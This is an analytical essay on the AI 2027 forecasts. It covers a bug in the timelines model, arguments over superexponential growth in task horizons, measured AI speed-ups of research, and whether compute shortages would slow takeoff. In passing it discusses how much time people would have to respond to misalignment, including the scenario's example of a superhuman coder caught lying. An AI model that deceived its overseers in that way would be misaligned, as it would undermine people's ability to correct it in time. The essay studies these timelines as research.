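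The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, but they had to guess where the curve would level off. When titotal estimated that level from the data instead, the fit implied that scores were already near their maximum. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve, because each forecaster entered his own date range. The AI Futures Project defends this as a reasonable adjustment but agrees that the write-up should have made it clearer. It has since dropped RE-Bench from its modelling and blames the weak design partly on a lack of time.

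### The bug and the new date

The strange result for 2022 came from a bug. Lifland meant the simulation to interpolate the extra speed that AI provides, which is the multiplier minus one. As the multiplier goes from 1.1 to 8.5, the extra speed rises from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through the work, the extra speed should be the geometric mean of those, 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06, so research in the middle of the simulation ran more than one and a half times as fast as he intended.

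Fixing this bug alone moved the median date for an SC back by about nine months. It also removed the multipliers below 1 and made the superexponential curve fit METR's past measurements much better, though the exponential curve now fit the oldest measurements worse. The AI Futures Project attributes the good fit largely to luck, since nobody had tested the model against past data before publishing it.

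Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change, worth 13 months in the time-horizon method, was a better treatment of diminishing returns. Another five months came from letting superexponential growth begin later in some runs. Together with some smaller changes, the corrections moved Lifland's median as follows:

| Version of the time-horizon method | Median date for an SC |
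|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 |
| May 2025 update | February 2029 |
| May update with the bug fixed | November 2029 |

The chance of a superhuman coder (SC) by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and described changes of this size as normal in such a young field.

A shift of 27 months is large for a model whose original median was 28 months away. The authors' stated beliefs changed less. Lifland's overall forecast in April 2025, which accounted for factors outside the model, already had a median of 2030. The corrected model agrees with that forecast better than the original did.

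### Do longer tasks get easier to master?

The AI Futures Project kept the superexponential curve and now thinks the 45% probability it gave that curve was too low. Its forecasts have still become later overall, partly because by December 2025 it had raised its estimate of the current doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months.

Its claim is about how the horizon responds to "effective compute", the amount of training computation a company would need to match an AI model if it used the methods of some fixed year. Effective compute rises when companies use more chips and when they find better algorithms. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, stresses that the timelines model has two separate causes of acceleration. One is that AI can make effective compute grow faster by helping with research. The other, which is the only one disputed here,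 is that each doubling of the horizon may need less effective compute than the one before.

The first argument for faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons is based on superintelligence (ASI), which would have an infinite time horizon because it would beat people at coding tasks of every length. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if companies build ASI with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some stage have been faster than exponential. METR made the same argument when it introduced the time horizon measure.

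An AI could be superhuman and still have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling on longer tasks and eventually dropped below 80%. Lifland thinks this unlikely, and gives the example of human coders sped up 100 times, who could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the coders could tell when they had succeeded, at least one attempt would work 87% of the time. The example works only if the attempts fail independently and success is easy to recognise. Both are doubtful for a project that takes years, because the same misunderstanding might ruin every attempt and checking the result could be a large task.

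Even if ASI has an infinite horizon, the argument only shows that the curve must bend upwards somewhere before ASI. An SC comes earlier, and by Lifland's threshold it needs a horizon of only 10 years. The horizon could double at a steady pace until an SC arrives, with the curve bending upwards afterwards. The AI Futures Project calls this conceivable but expects the change to be gradual enough to show up before an SC. That expectation brings the SC's date forward, but the argument about infinity doesn't support it.

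The second argument is an attempt to explain why the change would start early. Doubling a horizon from one minute to two depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends on planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. All long projects need these latter skills, so an AI that gets better at them should improve at many long tasks at once.

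Zvi finds this persuasive for people. He thinks someone who can reliably keep up a project for a year has solved most of the difficulty of keeping it up for ten. The remaining obstacles are mainly ageing and changing priorities, which don't affect an AI. He names compounding errors and longer planning horizons as the most likely obstacles, and expects systems that can recover from their failures to overcome both.

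Suppose an AI has the same chance in every hour of work of making a mistake that makes it fail the task. Halving that chance doubles the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, so task length grows exponentially if the error rate halves at regular intervals. Superexponential growth assumes that each halving comes sooner than the last. That could happen if one general skill, such as checking one's own work, catches most of the remaining mistakes. If those mistakes each need a different remedy, the halvings could just as well come more slowly. Nobody in this exchange offers evidence about which kind of mistake is more common.

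The curve also requires very fast progress within the range that matters for an SC. With the original central values, the horizon doubles from five working years to ten in 27 days, before counting any help from AI with research. A company can't add much computing power or data in that time, or count on finding a new algorithm, so the horizon could double that fast only if the AI had already learned almost everything it needed.

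Lifland tried to test his intuition by estimating how hard various doublings are without first working out what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave a cut of about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. He concluded that his curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones and the strong effect probably begins with tasks that take weeks or months. He does not consider this very strong evidence, since it reflects one person's experience of coding projects, but he had little other evidence.

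Those estimates point to a later date than the original curve. If doublings take a constant 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month, and each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 10 working years after about 56 months. That is roughly midway between the 37 months of the original curve and the 73 of the exponential one. The speedup would make almost no difference to Jurkovic's forecast, because his threshold of 1.5 months lies just past the point where it begins. How much the superexponential dispute matters therefore depends on how long a horizon an SC needs, and the two forecasters' estimates of that differed by a factor of 80.

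Based on this exchange, superexponential growth seems likely at some point before ASI but much less certain before an SC. The model that replaced this one in December 2025 kept the same type of curve, with a median cut of 8%.

### Whether to act on a flawed model

titotal doesn't mind people building rough models, but objects to "shoddy toy models" that look like rigorous research and lead people to change their lives. A physicist would want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or to have passed tests against data before anyone relied on it. titotal offers no alternative forecast, on the grounds that it would be shaky too, and recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

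The AI Futures Project answers that people can't avoid guessing how soon AI will advance. For example, law school costs a lot now and its benefits are spread over a career, so the decision to attend depends on how soon AI might take over lawyers' work. People who refuse to estimate a date usually act as if it were far off. The group says that "the alternative to modeling is vibes", and that it prefers to use both. It agrees that plans should be robust, but thinks a robust plan must also work if AI advances quickly.

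Zvi sides with the authors but agrees that nearly every input should have had more uncertainty, that the test with nanoseconds exposed a real fault, and that the speed-ups before an SC need rethinking. He would also look harder at whether the model should combine its two causes of acceleration. But he considers it unreasonable to apply the standards of physics to a question that nobody can postpone, and he thinks the criticisms change when things might happen without refuting the basic story. He thinks that even the least bad model available should be used only if it is good enough, and that this one is.

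Some readers who accepted most of the technical criticism still defended acting on the forecast. They thought most of the decisions they had seen people make because of it, such as saving less for retirement or postponing a family, were reasonable hedges that would do limited harm if AI came later. They were less sure that any plan for influencing government would work well whether AI came early or late. Someone who expects an SC in three years should try to influence the officials now in office, whereas someone who expects it in thirty should build up expertise, and splitting effort between the two may work badly in both cases. A false alarm can also damage campaigners' credibility.

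The corrections show that titotal was right to warn against relying on the model's precise dates, because the August 2027 date resulted from a bug and some missing diminishing returns. They don't justify ignoring the possibility of an early superhuman coder, since a 30% chance of one by the end of 2027 is still high enough to justify preparing.

### What a later superhuman coder does to the window

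Almost all of this exchange concerns the period before a superhuman coder (SC). The takeoff forecast doesn't use time horizons, so replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one does not change its estimate of 5.5 months from superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to ASI.

The bug hardly matters in the takeoff forecast either. Using the multiplier instead of the multiplier minus one makes a big difference when the multiplier is close to 1, as it was in 2025, but between a SAR and a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. Repeating the earlier reconstruction with 24 and 249 as the extra speed makes that stage less than 1% longer, which adds about a day to the window. Diminishing returns are a bigger issue after an SC, but the human-only times already allow for them.

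Under the corrected model, people have more time to prepare. Suppose a government needs until the end of 2027 to hire inspectors and set up a way to halt a dangerous project. Its chance of finishing before a superhuman coder (SC) arrives is 45% under the original model and 70% under the corrected one.

The evidence of misalignment must also appear before the SC for people to gain time to respond. The next table moves the SC from the model's original median to the corrected one and keeps the story's intervals, so ASI still arrives nine months after the SC.

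| When the evidence appears | Months to ASI, SC in August 2027 | Months to ASI, SC in November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027, whenever the SC arrives | 16 | 43 |
| One month after the SC | 8 | 8 |
| With the SAR | 4 | 4 |

All 27 months go to people who already have their evidence in January 2027, provided that it still applies to the systems that follow.

titotal does make one remark that would affect the lower rows. Among the few things the critique expresses confidence about is that a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress through better software without needing more chips, will not work. AI 2027's takeoff forecast assumes something very close to that. If the remark is right, the window could be many times longer, but the critique gives no argument for it.

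The doubts about long tasks could also apply to the takeoff. The short last stage, from SIAR to ASI, depends on much the same assumption as the second argument for superexponential growth, that skill at long projects transfers between fields. If each kind of long project needs its own training, an AI that is superhuman at research would need longer to master everything else. Doubling the human-only time for that stage would lengthen the window from 5.5 to 7.4 months.

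## What measured research speed-ups say about the assumed ones

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress in early 2026 is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast, this progress multiplier rises to 5 with the superhuman coder (SC) and 25 with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Nobody can measure the later values yet, but METR and Anthropic have tried to measure how much AI helps now. Their figures range from a slight slowdown to a fourfold gain, largely because they measured different things.

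### Trials with programmers

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had saved them time, and on average they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. Companies have since replaced the tools in that trial several times, so the measured slowdown is out of date. The developers' misjudgement still matters because many of the later figures are self-reported.

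A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, making them about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include zero effect.

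METR thinks both figures are too low. Some developers stayed out of the trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One developer withheld tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR also found the recorded times unreliable for people who ran several AI agents at once. It concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much more.

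An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), adjusts for the mix of tasks and developers, using values chosen to lean towards high speed-ups. This raises the estimated speed-up from about 6% for the whole sample to 20%. Gains could still have been much larger on the tasks developers never submitted, which no adjustment can recover.

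### What staff report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project, and the researcher would never have built it without AI.

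Value is a measure closer to what the takeoff forecast needs, but even these answers are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

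Anthropic's staff surveys show a much steeper rise, from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. The fourfold figure comes from a Slack poll of roughly 130 people about Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they now do with AI, many of which they would otherwise have skipped. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

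If staff had exaggerated equally in both surveys, the rise would still be real. But the error METR describes should grow as AI gets better, because people give it more work that they wouldn't have done themselves. Some earlier Anthropic polls also had fewer than 20 respondents, so the results could depend heavily on who happened to answer. The surveys are still good evidence that AI's help is growing quickly, but they don't reliably measure how large it is.

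### What the companies' records show

Company records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on memory. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But progress doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to the amount of code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

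A chart published by OpenAI and reproduced by Willison (2026) shows its median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This suggests that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but spending is an input to research, and the company could be paying far more for a modest gain.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research group that had judged how far AI could automate each of more than 60 AI research tasks. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up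 from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on over 90%. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

The 26% is a share of work, not a speed-up. If that share took people no time and AI gave no help with the rest, staff would get through everything 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The gain could be larger, since Claude helps with much of the remaining work, or smaller, since supervising Claude takes time. The share probably overstates progress, because easy extra work adds to the records whether or not it matters. Anthropic also used its own models for the rating, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in doing so and the lack of a standard method.

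In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the company's threshold for a "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

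These judgements may understate the speed-up. A company that sells AI has a reason to advertise large gains, but it also has a reason to play them down when they would cross one of its own safety thresholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already objected to the previous risk report, partly because Anthropic's argument overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

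The newest assessment dates from 5 November 2026, after Anthropic gave METR access to extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

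### Why faster coding gives a smaller gain in progress

The essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* distinguishes faster research labour from faster AI progress, because a shortage of computing power can limit progress even when AI is very good at research labour. Coding is only part of that labour, so a gain in coding speed produces a smaller gain in research labour and a still smaller one in overall progress.

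Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it four times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 of the time, and researchers work 1.6 times as fast.

Research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics that if a company divides its budget as well as it can, 1% more of an input raises total research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the cost. They cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If that share stayed fixed, research would speed up by the cube root of the gain in labour, so a 1.6-fold gain in labour would make research 1.17 times as fast.

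Finally, since only about half of AI progress comes from algorithms, a 17% gain in software research makes overall progress about 8% faster.

| Speed-up in | Coding four times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 1.6 | 2 |
| Software research | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| Overall AI progress | 1.08 | 1.13 |

These calculations are illustrative, and the assumption that coding takes half of researchers' time is only a guess. AI 2027's multipliers count only software research, so they correspond to the middle row. If the METR survey's figure of 1.4 to 2 times applies to research labour as a whole, software research goes about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. AI 2027's multiplier of 1.5 requires research labour to be 3.4 times as productive. Only Anthropic's fourfold figure is that high, and it's one of the least reliable measurements. The scenario's figure for early 2026 was therefore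 probably too high, although Anthropic's statement in August is consistent with research having reached that speed by the summer.

The last column is a bigger challenge to the forecast, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an SC to make software research 5 times faster, not 1.26 times. They would answer that the fixed cost share ignores the savings in computing power on which they based their estimate of 5. Whether an SC's multiplier is nearer 1.3 or 5 depends largely on the size of those savings, which none of the studies above measures.

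### Can AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and METR researchers, ask whether AI's contribution to research is already enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. AI 2027's takeoff requires such a feedback loop.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has risen by about 6.5 points each time the computing power used in training has grown by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so gaining one point requires an efficiency increase of roughly 1/6.5, or 15%.

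To work out how much research that takes, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency. The loop can therefore sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%. Below that, the AI doesn't add enough research to produce the next point, and progress slows unless more people or chips make up the difference.

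To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's survey suggests, the average gain is 9% per point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. If AI makes them twice as fast, the top of the range in METR's survey, the average gain is only 4% per point. A gain of 15% per point would require AI to make them more than nine times as fast.

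This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, the threshold rises again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

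An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Anthropic's survey figures rose by a factor of 3.2 in seven months. With the ECI rising by about 15 points a year, that would be roughly 14% per point, very close to the threshold. The true figure is lower, because Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend and the survey exaggerates. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as AI improves. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A loop that is too weak today could therefore be strong enough by the time an SC or a SAR arrives.

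Progress could also speed up and then stall. AI may speed up only the parts of research where a computer can easily check the result, such as making code run faster on a given chip. If that code already gets half of the chip's possible performance, no amount of AI labour can make it more than twice as fast. The speed-up would end once only problems AI can't help with remain.

The paper also raises the possibility that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving equally at other work, because skills that are hard to check need data that better algorithms can't supply. In AI 2027's terms, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) would then arrive on schedule and ASI much later. This delay would give people more time to respond to misalignment only if they kept control past the SIAR stage.

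### What a lower multiplier does to the window

If an SC makes research only twice as fast, the stage-time formula gives 8.7 months from SC to SAR instead of 4.8. The months after SAR don't change:

| SC multiplier | SC to SAR, months | SAR to ASI, months | SC to ASI, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 |
| 1.5 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 16.2 |

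With a multiplier of 2, a safety team that catches an SC lying, as OpenBrain's does with Agent-3, has about four more months to develop honesty tests before a SAR arrives.

Those four months depend on why today's speed-ups are lower than AI 2027 assumed. If current systems are simply less capable than OpenBrain's were at the same date, the SC will arrive later but may still make research five times faster. The stage after it gets longer only if AI *of a given capability* helps less than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. We can't distinguish these explanations from trials and surveys alone. Cunningham and colleagues divide the gain by the rise in capability, which is a better test because the result doesn't depend on when a particular model arrives.

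Present-day measurements could also cast doubt on the later multipliers, because Kokotajlo and Lifland based those largely on the guesses of a few current and former AI company employees. In METR's first trial, experienced developers misjudged a tool they had just been using, and an imaginary workforce of superhuman researchers is much harder to judge. If every later multiplier were 2.5 times too high, as the SC multiplier would be if its true value were 2 instead of 5, the response window would grow from 5.5 months to about 14. So far, though, this is only a reason to distrust the estimates, because a SAR also chooses which experiments to run, and a study of how much AI helps people write code can't measure how much that would add.

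Anthropic has some evidence on that skill from comparing Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the chance that the first SC is already a SAR at 15%, and fast progress on that skill would raise it. If the first SC were already a SAR, the extra months that a low SC multiplier seemed to provide would disappear.

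## Whether a shortage of computing power would slow takeoff

A company with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have far more research labour but no more chips. Researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and extra researchers can't supply the computing power for that. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a takeoff driven by software alone.

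In *When Decades Become Days*, a Second Thoughts essay on the assumptions behind AI 2027, Steve Newman describes how AI researchers work. They have plenty of ideas for better models but can't judge in advance which ones will succeed, so they train a model with each change and see whether it improves. Some compare the process to alchemy. Training is expensive, which keeps limiting how many experiments they can run.

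A company also needs chips to run its AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this need as a separate possible bottleneck. It looks less serious in AI 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect OpenBrain to have the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027 and to need only 5% of them for its AI workforce. Even if each AI researcher needed ten times as much computing power, half the chips would be left for everything else.

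### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a company has 10 researchers and enough chips for 10 experiments a week, and produces 10 useful findings. It then hires 90 more researchers but buys no more chips. If every finding takes one researcher and one experiment, the company still produces 10, because it can't run any more experiments. Labour and computing power are then perfect complements. But if half of the original findings came from thought alone and half from experiments that needed no thought, the company now produces 55, with 50 from thought and 5 from experiments. Labour and computing power are then perfect substitutes.

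Real research lies somewhere between these extremes. Economists describe where with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that keeps its costs down will use σ% more computing power per researcher. The standard formula for research effort is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power and L is labour, both measured relative to today, and γ is the weight on computing power. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If computing power stays at today's level, research can never go more than γ^(1/ρ) times as fast as it does today, however many researchers the company has. If σ is 1 or more, there is no such limit.

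Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that research would go at 40% of its normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. For any given elasticity, that assumption fixes γ, so it's possible to calculate what labour alone could achieve. These are new calculations:

| Elasticity | Speed-up if everyone works 30 times faster | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 19 |
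| 0.89 | 7.3 | About 4,500 |
| 1 | 7.8 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 9.8 | No limit |

Their own extrapolation corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1, because it assumes that every tenfold cut in computing power slows research by the same factor. The middle column shows that the choice of elasticity matters little for a workforce 30 times as fast, but it matters much more for the later milestones. With an elasticity of 0.7, no amount of ordinary labour could reach the SAR's multiplier of 25, let alone the 250 of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). With an elasticity of 0.89, the ceiling is higher than the multiplier of 2,000 for superintelligence (ASI), so it would hardly affect the scenario.

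### What companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they estimated how strongly the companies responded by using more of it per employee.

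Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But models also grew, and researchers may need larger experiments to test whether an idea works on the newest ones. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of experiments a company could run at close to full size, instead of its computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour and computing power are perfect complements.

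They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Data or method | Counting computing power | Counting near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

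Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the right-hand column, but changing how they calculate computing prices moves the main estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. With a standard error of 0.10, the true value could still be 1 or slightly more.

They point out that with an elasticity below 1, software progress can accelerate without limit only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed team of people could accelerate too, which they find implausible. But AI 2027 only needs research to go 2,000 times faster, not to accelerate without limit, and an elasticity of 0.89 could allow that.

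The right-hand column would be a serious problem for the scenario if the data behind it were better. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Because the ratio is fixed, the number of near-full-size experiments never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the close fit.

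The left-hand column has a different weakness. AI companies used more computing power per employee partly because they learned that larger models worked better, and they might have used more even if chips had not become cheaper. If so, 2.58 is too high an estimate of how easily computing power and employees can replace each other.

Work from 2026 has not settled whether a shortage of computing power would slow takeoff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but leaves a full account of experiments to future work.

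### Lessons from the rest of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a shortage of computing power to slow takeoff. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. They estimate that research spending accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while giving workers more equipment and other capital accounts for about half.

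Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most of AI's economic value may well come from uses other than research, but that research could still produce huge gains in capability in a short time. This is a good answer on the question of how much time there is to respond to misalignment, because that depends on how fast one company can improve its AI, which can happen before the effect shows up in national productivity.

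The argument about experiments is harder to dismiss. Erdil and Barnett think that if research needed only researchers, AI would be about as likely as not to keep accelerating its own software progress. But among the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each at three to four times a year. That suggests experiments are important, although it doesn't show how far clever researchers could do without them.

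As a rough guide to the elasticity, they use an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, they say, the acceleration would die out before software became ten times as efficient. They also note that programmers have been automating their own work for decades, with software libraries and more recently with AI, yet science has not accelerated dramatically.

Erdil and Barnett admit that this evidence is poor, and a factory is a doubtful guide to an AI company. A researcher might get ten times as much from a chip by choosing a better experiment, but a factory worker can't raise a machine's output that much by choosing its inputs more carefully. Their comparison is a reason to take a ceiling seriously, but not to settle on 0.7.

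They also expect AI to take over most ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others need things like laboratory skills or coordination with other people. If they are right, the public will have seen AI replace workers on a large scale before a SAR exists, and governments may take a warning about it more seriously.

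Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research takes a broad range of abilities, but they expect companies to automate it early because they have strong incentives to do so, the data is easy to get, and the work is mostly mental. Medical science is a poor comparison because, unlike AI research, it requires physical work such as handling tissue samples. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026 also suggests that research at AI companies won't be among the last jobs AI takes over.

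### A model without the feedback loop

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI automation might affect the world economy. Its results suggest a slower takeoff than AI 2027 describes, largely because of what drives software progress in it. The growth rate of software efficiency S is

growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

where θ, φ and λ are constants. Better AI doesn't enter this equation as research labour. It can speed up research only indirectly, by automating other work, enlarging the economy and so making more money available. Epoch chose spending because it was simpler than keeping track of human and AI researchers separately.

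Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this removes the direct loop in which better software speeds up research. They are right that the model can't be evidence against a loop it leaves out. They add that Epoch doesn't claim its predictions are accurate for the period around full automation, which is when the window for responding to misalignment would occur.

*GATE* also puts an upper limit on software efficiency, and growth slows as efficiency approaches it. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the default limit is 10,000 times today's level, which they consider far too low. An earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson used a trillion. Both figures are guesses, since nobody knows the true limit. On the logarithmic scale that *GATE* uses, a hundredfold improvement covers half the distance to 10,000, so it would halve the rate of further improvement. With a limit of a trillion, it would reduce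 the rate by only a sixth.

The model is more useful on the supply of chips. The paper describing it cites an estimate that a new semiconductor factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. If experiments turned out to be the bottleneck, a company couldn't relieve it within AI 2027's timeframe by having new factories built. It would have to rely on chips already on order or divert chips from serving its customers.

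### Better experiments and smaller ones

In AI 2027, AI research goes about 2,500 times faster by the time ASI arrives, which is roughly a decade of progress every day and a half. Newman shows what this could involve by splitting it into four gains:

- Choose experiments that are 10 times as valuable.
- Learn 5 times as much from each one.
- Avoid the bugs that would otherwise ruin half of them, for a factor of 2.
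- Use 25 times less computing power per experiment.

These four improvements multiply to 2,500. Newman considers each of them remarkable on its own, though he accepts that a superintelligence would have better ideas than his. All four get more out of the same chips, which leaves open how much more an AI could get.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar point in their reply to the objection from Amdahl's law, that the tasks AI can't speed up will limit research as a whole. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, research could go much more than twice as fast, because each experiment would be more useful.

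This answers the objection from Amdahl's law, which assumes that the company does the same tasks as before, only faster. It also shows that progress can speed up even when the number of chips is fixed. In the formula above, better choices raise the ceiling by getting more progress from each unit of computing power.

But the reply doesn't show how far the ceiling would rise. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, an AI that chose only successful experiments would get ten times as many improvements from the same chips. To do better than that, it would have to find bigger improvements or learn more from each result. If Newman is right that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work, some of that uncertainty may remain however intelligent the AI is.

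Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that the best possible choice of experiments would yield at least a thousandfold gain over the best human. They point to the large differences between researchers at the same company and the very high salaries of the best ones. They also speculate that a far larger human population would include someone about ten times better than anyone alive, which would be close to an SIAR. The salaries are good evidence that research taste matters now, when computing power is already scarce, but weak evidence for a thousandfold gain.

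Running smaller experiments is the more concrete reply, because researchers already do it. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders would gain a factor of 1.2 to 2 this way, and that SARs would gain a further factor of 1.5 to 3. Even the highest estimates multiply to a factor of 6, well short of the 25 in Newman's example. The remaining gain would have to come from AI beyond the SAR level.

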